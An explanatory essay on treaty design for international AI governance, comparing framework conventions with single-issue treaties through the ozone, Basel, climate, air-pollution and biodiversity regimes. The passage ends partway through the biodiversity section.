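# Framework Conventions and Single-Issue Treaties as Models for Governing AI

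## What is a framework convention, and how does it differ from a single-issue treaty?

States that want binding international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) can negotiate either a framework convention or a set of single-issue treaties. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets goals, general duties and decision-making bodies, and leaves the detailed rules to later agreements, usually called protocols. A single-issue treaty sets detailed rules for one problem, such as autonomous weapons or safety tests for the most capable models. Governments used a framework convention for climate change in 1992 and a single-issue treaty to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

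In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) say that most proposed AI treaties are single-issue ones. The two are researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, and they favour a framework convention. They also complain that proposals for new international AI bodies tend to borrow a model from another field by loose analogy and skip the design of the underlying treaty. That is a serious omission, because the design determines which duties bind which states, and from what date.

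### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement under international law, normally between states. International law has no legislature, and a treaty creates duties only for those that accept it. The general rules on making and applying treaties are themselves set out in a treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Its preamble cites the principles of free consent, good faith and *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that parties must keep their agreements.

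States consent to a treaty in stages, which the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) describes. Negotiators first settle a text. An international conference can adopt it by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind any state. States then sign the treaty. For most large treaties, a state that signs has not yet consented to be bound, but it has shown that it is willing to continue and must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It consents when it ratifies. Between signature and ratification, its government has time to win approval at home and pass the laws it will need. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

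Even then, the treaty may not bind the state yet, because it must first enter into force. A multilateral treaty usually does so once a fixed number of states have consented. Some treaties also require that certain categories of state be among them, or that a waiting period pass. The 1969 convention defines a "party" as a state that has consented to the treaty and for which the treaty is in force, and a "third State" as one that is not a party. An AI treaty that the United States or China declined to ratify would therefore place no duties on that country, however many others joined. A state can also ratify with a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state, provided the treaty allows it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose.

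A declaration can look much like a treaty without being legally binding. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations and not taking on legal duties. The United Nations Treaty Collection gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example. But some declarations are binding treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China. A declaration's legal status depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, which can be hard to establish.

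Up to 2024, governments' joint work on AI produced mostly non-binding texts. Villalobos and Maas point to recommendations from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, and from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, as well as declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. A government that ignores one of these texts may face criticism, but it does not violate a treaty.

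### Taking the definition apart

Villalobos and Maas define framework conventions as "generally multilateral law-making treaties" that produce their rules in two steps. The convention leaves the obligations and the means of carrying them out underspecified, and protocols then specify them. The definition builds on work by the international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück. In *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, Matz-Lück (2009) points out that the law contains no definition or fixed model of a framework convention, only a set of features that such treaties tend to share. The definition is therefore a scholars' summary of what states have done, and some treaties will fit it badly.

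A treaty is "law-making", in the technical sense used here, if each party owes its duties whether or not the others perform theirs. For example, a state must still protect the ozone layer even if a neighbour neglects its own duty to do so. In an interdependent treaty, such as an exchange of tariff cuts, each side's performance depends on the other's.

Framework conventions are "generally multilateral" because loose duties meet less political resistance, so drafters can aim for most or all states to join. Some are regional, however, such as the Carpathian countries' framework convention for their mountains and the cooperative framework agreement for the Nile basin.

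The two-step process distinguishes framework conventions from other treaties. Negotiators deliberately leave unresolved some questions that must be answered to reach the treaty's objectives, and they create a procedure for answering them. These questions can concern institutional arrangements as well as duties, such as how states will report on their conduct and who will check the reports. Matz-Lück allows the detailed rules to come in "parallel or subsequent" agreements, which is slightly wider than the definition in Villalobos and Maas, where the detailed rules come afterwards. Under the wider definition, states could open a framework convention and its first protocols for signature on the same day.

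The United Nations Treaty Collection distinguishes six kinds of instrument called a "protocol". One kind contains specific obligations that carry out the general objectives of an earlier framework convention. The standard example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, on substances that deplete the ozone layer. A treaty can also have a protocol without being a framework convention. The 1967 protocol on refugees, for example, supplements the 1951 refugee convention. Most protocols of the Montreal kind are open only to states that have already joined the framework convention, known as the parent convention. Joining the parent convention does not commit a state to any protocol; it must ratify each one separately.

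The alternative to a framework convention is the piecemeal approach. States regulate one part of a larger problem, as it stands when they negotiate, and set up no mechanism for further agreements. If another part later becomes urgent, they negotiate a new treaty, possibly with different members. "Piecemeal" is a somewhat loaded word, and those who use it tend to prefer frameworks. A single-issue treaty may be narrow because its drafters lacked ambition, or because the problem is narrow and the states already know what they want to do about it.

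### Objectives, commitments and institutions

A framework convention normally contains at least three types of clause, and existing treaties supply a short example of each.

An objectives clause states the purpose of a convention and of every protocol made under it. The long-term objective of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* is the "stabilization of greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere" at a level low enough that human activity does not dangerously disturb the climate. The clause also covers the convention's "related legal instruments", so later negotiators can judge a draft protocol against it. It does not give the level in figures, which left a lot of room for states to disagree about it.

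A clause of broad commitments requires the parties to act on a problem without specifying exactly what they must do. Under Article 2 of the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the parties "shall take appropriate measures" to protect human health and the environment from the effects of human activities that modify the layer. The article doesn't specify any chemicals, quantities or dates, but it does refer to measures under "those protocols in force to which they are party", so the convention already provides for later protocols.

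An institutional clause creates the bodies that will keep the process going. The most important is usually the conference of the parties (COP), a regular meeting of the member states supported by a permanent secretariat. The wording can be brief. Article 15 of the *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, adopted in 1989, begins: "A Conference of the Parties is hereby established." The article also empowers the conference to "consider and adopt protocols as required".

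InforMEA, the UN's portal for environmental treaties, lists this institutional function first in its definition of a framework convention and the general duties second. That ordering has some merit. Many ordinary treaties also contain vague duties or have a secretariat, and Villalobos and Maas concede that no single clause is unique to framework conventions. The type is recognisable by the combination of these clauses with institutions whose job includes producing further treaties.

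### A vague duty is still a duty

A framework convention's broad commitments, such as a duty to take "appropriate measures", are legally binding even though they are vague. They bind each party from the day the convention enters into force for that party, whether or not a protocol ever follows. A party to the ozone convention that took no measures at all would be in breach.

Anything short of that is difficult to prove. A party that took feeble measures could argue that they were appropriate, and Article 2 supports this argument because parties are to act "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". So a vague duty has the same legal status as a precise one, but other states will find it much harder to prove a violation. This is the main reason the second step matters so much.

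The law of treaties gives framework conventions no special treatment. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969, years before the two-step technique became established, and it has no separate rules for framework conventions. The parent convention and each protocol are separate treaties, and each must be negotiated, signed and ratified. Any shortcut has to be in the text that the parties accepted. For example, if a treaty has no amendment procedure, an amendment needs the consent of all the parties. Matz-Lück therefore warns that framework conventions and protocols are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. A framework may be quicker or more adaptable, as is often claimed, but only if its drafters include provisions that make it so.

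A treaty's type depends on its clauses, and its title is only weak evidence of it. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, titles normally have no overriding legal effect, although they can hint at what the parties were aiming for. The 1985 *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* does not have "framework" in its title, but it is a textbook framework convention, with articles on general obligations, a conference of the parties, a secretariat and the adoption of protocols. A treaty with "framework" in its title but no provision for later agreements would fall outside the definition.

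### From pure framework to self-standing treaty

Framework conventions and single-issue treaties differ by degree, according to how much of the substance is binding from the start and how much is left to a later agreement. The ozone convention is close to a pure framework. It requires parties to cooperate, do research and take appropriate measures, but the limits on particular chemicals came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol.

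The Basel Convention is a hybrid convention, meaning a framework convention that also contains specific obligations on some issues from the start. Its rules on shipping hazardous waste are very detailed and appear in the convention itself, not in a later protocol. The exporting state must notify the other states concerned in writing, or make the exporter do so. It may not let the shipment begin until the importing state has consented in writing and confirmed that a contract exists for sound disposal. A transit state that is a party has 60 days to respond. If a shipment that had consent cannot be completed and no other sound arrangement is possible, the exporting state must ensure that the waste is returned, normally within 90 days. If the shipment was illegal because of the exporter's conduct, the period is 30 days. Parties may not trade such waste with non-parties unless a separate agreement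 with comparable standards covers the trade.

Alongside these rules, the treaty contains vague duties of the familiar sort, such as keeping the generation of waste to a minimum, "taking into account social, technological and economic aspects". The negotiators left rules on liability and compensation for damage entirely to a later protocol, which Article 12 requires the parties to cooperate in adopting "as soon as practicable". Villalobos and Maas, drawing on Matz-Lück, explain that states use a hybrid to write down in detail what they already agree on and leave the controversial or uncertain questions for later.

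The liability protocol that was to be adopted "as soon as practicable" took ten years. According to the Basel Convention secretariat, a working group began on the elements of a protocol after the 1989 conference, formal negotiations opened in 1993, and the conference of the parties adopted the text in December 1999. The protocol makes the exporter strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) until the disposer takes possession of the waste, and the disposer strictly liable from then on. It has never entered into force. Twenty states must consent to it, and the United Nations' record of the *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation* (1999) shows that 12 have. Thirteen states signed it, ten of them European, but Colombia is the only signatory that went on to ratify it.

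The hybrid form limited the damage from the liability protocol's failure, because the shipping rules were in the parent convention and did not depend on the protocol. If the negotiators had put the shipping rules in a protocol as well, those rules would have needed a second round of ratifications. Liability was a hard subject, though, and insisting on settling it in 1989 too might have left them without a convention.

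A parent convention with detailed rules can also be slow to change. In 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention adopted an amendment that bans a listed group of mainly wealthy states from exporting hazardous waste to states outside the group. The amendment set a deadline of 31 December 1997 for ending exports of waste for recycling, but it did not enter into force until 5 December 2019, almost 22 years after that deadline.

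Self-standing treaties such as the 1997 mine ban are at the far end of the scale. The mine ban sets out its prohibitions in full and does not plan for a series of further treaties, so a state can read all of its substantive obligations before ratifying. Its parties also meet regularly, so holding such meetings does not make a single-issue treaty a framework convention.

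## How does a general duty become a specific rule?

Parties to a framework convention can turn a general duty into a specific rule by five legal routes. They can adopt a protocol, amend a treaty, add or change an annex, adjust an existing limit by vote, or interpret a duty in a decision of the conference of the parties (COP). The routes differ mainly in whether a state must consent again before the new rule binds it. Thomas Gehring's *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (2007) examines all five in environmental law, and the parties to the ozone treaties have used all of them.

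The table gives the rules of the 1985 convention on the ozone layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol. The parties must try for consensus on amendments, annexes and adjustments, and may vote only as a last resort.

| Route | Who proposes | Vote if consensus fails | New ratification? | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New protocol | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | States that ratify the protocol |
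| Amendment | Any party | Three quarters (convention) or two thirds (protocol) | Yes | Parties that ratify the amendment |
| Annex | Any party | Same as for an amendment | No | All parties except those that opt out within six months |
| Adjustment | Not specified | Two thirds, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | No | All parties to the protocol |
| Decision of the parties | Parties or their working groups | Two thirds, under the protocol's rules of procedure | No | Disputed |

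Consensus means that no representative raises a blocking objection. It is weaker than unanimity because nobody has to vote in favour, and a government with no opinion counts as agreeing. A government that dislikes a draft therefore has to object while the others are still drafting. Negotiators put disputed wording in square brackets and try to resolve the objections one at a time. Gehring notes that by the end even indifferent governments have usually got used to the text, which makes it hard to reopen.

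### Protocols and amendments

A protocol needs its own round of ratification and binds only the states that ratify it. Article 8 of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, in the Centre for International Law's edition, allows the Conference of the Parties (COP) to adopt a protocol at a meeting if the secretariat has circulated the draft at least six months earlier. The article does not specify the majority needed for adoption. Majorities of two thirds or three quarters are common across environmental treaties, according to Gehring.

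The parties can adopt an amendment to an existing treaty over a minority's objections, but it binds only those that ratify it. Under Article 9, an amendment enters into force 90 days after three quarters of the convention's parties, or two thirds of a protocol's parties, have ratified it.

This respects each state's consent, but it leaves parties bound by different rules. In November 2004 the Montreal Protocol had 188 parties. By Gehring's count, its 1990 amendment was in force for 175 of them, the 1992 amendment for 164, the 1997 amendment for 121 and the 1999 amendment for 84. As amendments accumulate, it becomes harder to work out which duties any two parties owe each other.

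Amendments are also slow, so the ozone negotiators let their 1990 London amendment enter into force after only 20 ratifications, when two thirds of the parties would have been about 38. Delegates disputed whether this was proper. Gehring concluded in an earlier article, *International Environmental Regimes*, that the wording of the convention did not authorize it and that the parties might have tacitly changed the rule.

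### Annexes with a right to opt out

The parties adopt an annex by the same vote as an amendment, but they do not have to ratify it. A party that cannot accept the annex has six months from the official notification to opt out in writing. After that, the annex binds every other party, including those whose governments never considered it.

Annex D of the Montreal Protocol shows how this works. It lists products that contain ozone-depleting chemicals, such as car air conditioners, refrigerators and aerosols. Parties that accepted the list had to ban imports of those products from states outside the protocol. The parties adopted the annex in Nairobi in June 1991, and the UN Secretary-General circulated it on 27 November. It took effect exactly six months later, within a year of its adoption, for every party except Singapore, according to the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal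 Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). On the last day of those six months, Singapore had notified the United Nations that it could accept only aerosols and some cooling equipment for the time being, because it was still studying whether the other controls were feasible. It accepted the full list on 20 April 1993, eleven months after the annex took effect for the other parties, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

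States accept this procedure partly because drafters limit what an annex can contain. Article 10 of the ozone convention restricts annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. A new annex that would in effect amend the treaty cannot enter into force until the amendment does.

Older treaties put much more into their annexes. The schedule to the 1946 whaling convention contains the rules for protecting whales, and parties to the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species use annexes to decide which animals and plants to protect. Some of those decisions, such as those on elephants, have been bitterly contested. Gehring suggests these disputes may be why later drafters reserved annexes for technical details and moved the important rules into protocols, which are slower but leave states with more control.

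Opting out also creates a worry that a state will be bound while a competitor is free. Some treaties address this by letting objections block a change for everyone. Under the 1992 Baltic Sea convention, a single objection blocks a change to an annex, while the 1979 convention on European wildlife requires objections from a third of the parties. The whaling convention instead automatically gives the other members more time to opt out once one has done so.

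### Adjustments that bind every party

The procedure in Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol is the most far-reaching of the five because it has no opt-out. The parties may "adjust" the size and timing of cuts based on regular scientific, technical and economic assessments. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the parties meet to consider it. An adopted adjustment binds all parties, including any that voted against it, and enters into force six months after official notification.

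The voting rule has changed since 1987. Under the original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (*Official Journal of the European Communities*, 1988), the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the biggest consumers together could block an adjustment. The London amendment, in the UN Environment Programme's text, replaced this consumption test with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties, which gave each group a veto.

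Each party accepted Article 2(9) when it ratified the protocol, so it consented in advance to being outvoted on a narrow set of questions. An adjustment can speed up the cuts for a chemical that the protocol already controls, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, and therefore fresh ratifications. Later adjustments for a chemical added by amendment bind only the states that ratified that amendment.

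Even so, this was a lot for governments to accept. Gehring explains that the chemicals were well known and that negotiators already expected to phase them out, so the risk was limited. The earlier article adds that governments accepted a flexible procedure in return for milder initial cuts. As of 2007, the parties had made every adjustment by consensus and had never outvoted a government to impose a cut, though the power to do so may have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise. The procedure had clearly made adjustments faster, but Gehring knew of no other treaty that had copied it.

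### Decisions that interpret a duty

The quickest route is a decision at the COP, or at a protocol's own meeting of the parties, because it needs no ratification and can apply immediately. For example, the Montreal Protocol allowed some countries to raise production above 1986 levels in certain circumstances. In 1989 the parties decided by consensus to ban exports of this extra output to states outside the protocol, a restriction the protocol itself did not contain.

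It is often unclear whether such decisions are legally binding, and Gehring observes that parties tend to avoid the question, since arguing about it in principle might lose them a useful tool. They mostly comply anyway, because the decision is often part of a larger bargain that would collapse if one side withdrew. But parties sometimes do dispute a decision's legal force. The Basel Convention's ban on waste exports from wealthy states began as a COP decision in 1994. Some parties denied that the COP could change their obligations this way, so the parties adopted the ban again as an amendment in 1995.

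The International Court of Justice (2025) has since addressed the legal effect of such decisions in an advisory opinion on climate change. In Lucas Carlos Lima's summary, a decision can bind if the treaty gives the COP that power. Otherwise, it can still affect how a court reads the treaty if it shows substantial agreement among the parties on what the treaty means. Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 900 climate decisions might now count as agreements of this kind, and warns that negotiators may start to draft more defensively. An advisory opinion does not itself bind states, but a consensus decision now seems more likely to have legal consequences than it did when Gehring was writing.

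### Chlorofluorocarbons, from "appropriate measures" to zero

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers used as spray-can propellants, coolants and solvents, and to make plastic foam. The 1985 convention required its parties to take "appropriate measures", including controlling activities "should it be found" that these damaged the ozone layer or were likely to. It did not specify who would make that finding or how much control would be enough.

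The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, turned the general duty into numerical limits. It limited each party's consumption of five CFCs, defined as production plus imports minus exports, to a percentage of its 1986 level, and set similar limits on production. The limits applied to the five combined. A government multiplied the tonnage of each CFC by a figure for its ozone-depleting potential and added the results, so it could choose which of the five to cut first.

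The parties then tightened the schedule twice under Article 2(9), in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the London text, and UNEP's *Annex I* (1992) reproduces the Copenhagen text. The table shows when each limit on yearly CFC consumption was due to take effect.

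| Ceiling (share of 1986 level) | 1987 protocol | 1990 adjustment | 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 1989 | No change | No change |
| 80% | July 1993 | Dropped | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | Dropped |
| 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15% | – | January 1997 | Dropped |
| 0% | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |

The original protocol never required a phase-out. Even its 50% cut was provisional, as the parties could cancel it by a two-thirds vote if the majority represented two thirds of their consumption. Five years later the same treaty required zero. (The London text also contains a ceiling of 150%, which looks like a step backwards. It covers the 18 months from July 1991 to December 1992, and only moved the accounting to calendar years.)

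At both meetings the parties also adopted amendments to control further chemicals, so the two procedures can be compared directly. The London adjustment entered into force for every party on 7 March 1991. The London amendment entered into force 17 months later, on 10 August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it. The Copenhagen adjustment took effect on 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and the Copenhagen amendment on 14 June 1994 (United Nations, 1994). These gaps would have been wider if the negotiators had not lowered the number of ratifications the London amendment needed.

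The treaty still allowed some production after the limit fell to zero in 1996. The parties could exempt uses they agreed were essential. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay compliance by ten years, and factories could go on making some CFCs to meet those countries' basic needs. The Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which includes the later changes, reduces this production allowance to 80% of the 1995–97 average in 2003, 50% in 2005, 15% in 2007 and zero in 2010. The move from the vague duty of 1985 to a phase-out in the wealthier countries therefore took less than 11 years, and ending the last of these production allowances took 25 years.

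The ozone treaties have worked. The parent convention reached universal participation in September 2009, with 196 parties, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2009). The United Nations (2018) reported that the ozone layer was healing and should recover by around the middle of the century.

### How much of the success was due to the two-step form?

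Governments were already negotiating limits on CFCs before they adopted the ozone convention, which is the usual example used to promote framework conventions. The Vienna conference had a draft CFC protocol on its agenda. Its Final Act, which UNEP published with the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), notes "considerable progress" on the protocol but adds that the working group had been unable to finish it. According to Gehring, the convention had no hard limits because the states could not agree on any. So the two-step form came about because negotiators signed what they had agreed on and kept negotiating the rest, not because they chose it for its merits.

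They also adopted a resolution asking the head of UNEP to convene a new working group, authorising a conference to adopt a CFC protocol "if possible in 1987", and urging states to control their emissions in the meantime. The conference took place on schedule. The Basel Convention set no target year for its liability protocol, which took ten years to adopt. Liability was a harder subject, so the target year cannot explain the whole difference. But naming the next protocol and setting a target year is a much stronger second step than creating a general power to adopt protocols.

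The convention's institutions did not produce the 1987 text, because they did not exist yet. A note to a reprint of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows that the convention entered into force on 22 September 1988, a year after the protocol was signed. There was no COP to adopt the protocol, and governments negotiated it within UNEP. The convention did supply a secretariat and the procedures for amendments and annexes that the protocol later used, but a self-standing treaty on CFCs could have contained similar clauses. Article 2(9), which governments used to lower the CFC limits from 50% to zero, is in the protocol and not in the parent convention. The ozone case is therefore good evidence for writing adjustable limits into a treaty, but weaker evidence for signing a general treaty first.

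There is still a case for the framework. Gehring argues that a convention defines the problem, settles who takes part in the talks, and keeps pressure on reluctant governments, which face new science and demands from other states at every meeting. But George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom have criticised the idea that treaties can start without substance and evolve from there, and Lawrence Susskind has called the convention-protocol approach "fundamentally flawed". The ozone case does not settle the disagreement, because new evidence appeared at about the same time as the convention. Until 1985, the argument for controlling CFCs rested on theory and atmospheric models. That year, scientists published the first observations of actual ozone loss, and governments might then have moved to binding cuts with or without a convention.

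A deal among relatively few governments could cover much of the problem. Delegations from 58 states and the European Community attended the Montreal conference. Only 25 of those states, plus the Community, signed at once, but the signatories included most of the major polluters.

Industry also had alternatives to CFCs. The early talks dealt with spray cans, which were relatively easy to make without them. Refrigeration, foams and solvents were harder, and by 1990, in Gehring's account, how fast the parties could make cuts depended on the available technology. The parties had a panel assess the substitutes, and representatives of the major companies that made CFCs and were developing replacements prepared its report. The panel's finding that a faster phase-out was feasible therefore also indicated that industry could accept one. The parties used their decisions to send industry "strong signals"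 about which chemicals had a future, so the rules probably brought some of the technology forward. This feedback between rules and technology came from the protocol's review process, which began informally almost as soon as the text was signed.

Article 4 of the protocol also restricted trade with non-parties. It required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of entry into force. From 1993, developing countries in the protocol could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Other parties still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption, so each tonne they sold to a non-party counted against their own limit. A state that stayed out could therefore expect to lose both customers and suppliers. It could escape the import bans only if the parties found that it was complying with the limits anyway. The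 treaty text does not show how many governments joined for this reason, but the incentive was strong, and it would have worked just as well in a single-issue treaty.

In 1990 the parties also created an interim fund of up to 240 million dollars for the first three years, to help developing countries pay for ozone-friendly technology. Gehring credits the fund with opening the way for important developing countries to join. Neither the convention nor the protocol provided specifically for a fund, and the negotiators of 1987 had evidently not considered one. The parties set it up by a simple decision that applied immediately, and put it on a permanent legal footing through the London amendment. This counts in favour of permanent institutions, because a treaty without regular meetings would have needed a new diplomatic conference to do the same.

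The adjustments may also have merely recorded what the most powerful governments had already decided to do. The European Community's environment ministers announced in March 1989 that they would phase out CFCs by the end of the century, and the London adjustment adopted the same date a year later. The Copenhagen changes brought the worldwide schedule into line with American and European plans from earlier in 1992, according to *Chemical Week*'s *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters*. Gehring also sees influence in the other direction, since the ministers acted in 1989 under pressure from a series of international conferences on the ozone layer. Both accounts can be true, but if the largest economies were going to stop using CFCs anyway, Article 2(9)'s contribution was to extend their timetable to every other party within months, without waiting for dozens of parliaments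 to approve it.

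## What have framework conventions achieved in environmental and health law?

The ozone treaties went from a general duty to a phase-out in about eleven years, and no other framework convention has matched that. The conventions on climate change, biodiversity, European air pollution and tobacco all gained wide membership, and each led to at least one protocol. They differ widely in how long their protocols took, how much those protocols required, and whether anyone can show that they changed outcomes.

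### How long did the protocols take?

The table includes the Paris Agreement, although it is not called a protocol, because it is a separate treaty under the climate convention and open only to that convention's parties. All figures are in years.

| Parent convention (in force) | Protocol | Adopted | In force | Adoption to entry into force | Parent's entry into force to protocol's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
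| Air pollution (Mar 1983) | Monitoring finance | Sep 1984 | Jan 1988 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| | Sulphur (Helsinki) | Jul 1985 | Sep 1987 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| | Nitrogen oxides | Oct 1988 | Feb 1991 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| | Volatile organic compounds | Nov 1991 | Sep 1997 | 5.9 | 14.5 |
| | Sulphur (Oslo) | Jun 1994 | Aug 1998 | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| | Heavy metals | Jun 1998 | Dec 2003 | 5.5 | 20.8 |
| | Persistent organic pollutants | Jun 1998 | Oct 2003 | 5.3 | 20.6 |
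| | Several pollutants (Gothenburg) | Nov 1999 | May 2005 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Biodiversity (Dec 1993) | Cartagena | Jan 2000 | Sep 2003 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| | Nagoya | Oct 2010 | Oct 2014 | 4.0 | 20.8 |
| Climate (Mar 1994) | Kyoto | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| | Paris | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 0.9 | 22.6 |
| Tobacco (Feb 2005) | Illicit trade | Nov 2012 | Sep 2018 | 5.9 | 13.6 |

Villalobos and Maas use the last column as evidence that protocols can take years. They count 11 years for Kyoto, 22 for Paris, 10 for Cartagena and 21 for Nagoya. Their counts are right except for Paris, which is slightly low, evidently because they subtracted calendar years.

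The measure is less convincing because it combines the time before an agreement's adoption with the time from adoption to entry into force. For most of the 22.6 years counted for Paris, governments were working under Kyoto or arguing about its replacement. The Paris Agreement entered into force within eleven months of its adoption. Nagoya's 20.8 years include a decade before the parties had agreed to negotiate it. The time from adoption to entry into force is a better measure of the delay from a second round of ratification. The median across the 13 agreements is about four years, and Kyoto took more than seven.

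Four years is still a long time for a fast-moving problem. A single-issue treaty would have to wait for ratifications too, but only once.

### Climate: specific limits, then a step back

The 1992 climate convention requires all its parties to draw up national programmes against climate change. The wealthier parties also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, but the wording was so loose that a state could miss the aim without clearly breaking the treaty.

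The Kyoto Protocol set numerical emission limits for industrialised states, which together were to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. The protocol text left much of its operation undefined, and the parties settled the detailed rules in a package of COP decisions at Marrakesh in 2001, according to the climate secretariat's archived page *Kyoto Protocol*.

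To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including states responsible for 55% of the industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had the largest share, signed but never ratified. After it rejected the protocol in 2001, the other states could reach the emissions threshold only with Russia, which ratified in late 2004. The clause was meant to protect states from being bound while the big emitters were not, but it also gave Russia a great deal of bargaining power and delayed the protocol's entry into force by several years.

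The United Nations treaty record lists 192 parties to the Kyoto Protocol, but most of them had no emissions limit to meet. Canada had one and withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above it.

The second round of limits went worse. The parties adopted the Doha Amendment on 8 December 2012 to cover the years 2013 to 2020. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's current page, *The Kyoto Protocol*, the amendment needed 144 acceptances and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it regulated. Some governments kept to their limits anyway, but for eight years the amendment did not legally require them to.

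Kyoto's achievements are disputed. The states that remained bound by their first-round limits met them, though some did so by buying credits from abroad. Much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc in the early 1990s, before the protocol existed. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60% higher than in 1990. Villalobos and Maas cite a 2021 review by Isak Stoddard and colleagues, which suggests that the parent convention's lack of concrete duties may have contributed to the delay in cutting emissions. That is plausible, but the main emitters could not agree on concrete duties in 1992, and a stricter convention might have had fewer members.

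The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped negotiated limits. Each party must submit a national target, renew it every five years and take domestic measures towards it, but it chooses the target itself and does not breach the agreement by missing it. Nearly every state joined. The rules under a framework convention do not necessarily get stricter with time. The climate regime began with a vague duty, set specific limits for some states in 1997, and then adopted procedural duties for all parties that leave the substance to each government.

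The United States, the world's largest economy, left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That same month its government announced that it would also leave the agreement's parent treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. This would be more serious, because a later American government would have to rejoin the convention before it could return to Paris. The institutions work as before for the remaining states, but the results fall far short of the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century.

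### Air pollution: eight protocols and a large fall in emissions

The 1979 convention on long-range air pollution is the most productive of the four framework conventions. States from both sides of the Cold War signed it, mainly because sulphur from power stations was falling as acid rain in other countries. Its central duty is very weak, since it only requires the parties to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible".

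The first protocol, in 1984, shared out the cost of a monitoring network but set no limits on pollution. The network measured pollutants across the continent and estimated how much of each country's acid rain came from abroad, which gave later negotiators a common set of figures. One of the better arguments for starting with a framework is that governments that will not yet accept limits may agree to pay for measurement.

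The second protocol, signed in Helsinki in 1985, required every party to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out. A flat percentage was simple, but it ignored how much damage a country's emissions did and how much the cuts would cost. The Oslo protocol of 1994 replaced it with a different limit for each country, based partly on how much acid the soils and lakes downwind could absorb. Britain, which had refused to cut by 30%, accepted a cut of 80% by 2010. The Gothenburg protocol of 1999 set national ceilings for four pollutants.

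By 1993 the parties to the Helsinki protocol had together cut sulphur emissions by more than half, well beyond what the protocol required. European sulphur emissions have fallen by around 80% since 1990.

It is much harder to show that the protocols caused the fall in emissions. Countries were switching from coal to gas, eastern European industry was shrinking, and the European Union was passing its own binding laws on power stations. States that already planned to cut emissions were also the most likely to ratify. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova tested the Helsinki protocol in 2005 with a method that accounts for this self-selection. They found that the states that ratified had cut their emissions, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. Their result covers only the crudest of the eight protocols, and it can't show how the monitoring network affected opinion in countries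 that were not planning to act. Still, emissions fell by 50% under a treaty that required a 30% cut, which suggests that its members would have cut more than it required anyway.

### Biodiversity: protocols on trade, not on conservation

The 1992 biodiversity convention requires its parties to make national conservation plans and protect ecosystems and species, mostly "as far as possible and as appropriate". Almost every state has joined except the United States, which signed but did not ratify. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* models how much environmental treaties could achieve if fully carried out, and weights membership by the size of members' economies. The convention scores 0.714 out of 1 on that measure because the United States is not a member.

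Its two main protocols deal with matters at the edge of that general duty. The Cartagena Protocol covers genetically modified organisms that cross borders. An exporter of modified seeds, for example, must notify the importing country and get its consent before the first shipment. The convention had required the parties to consider a protocol on this subject, which probably helped them adopt one within about six years. But the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all large exporters of farm products, never joined, so the protocol binds many importers but few of the exporters it was written for.

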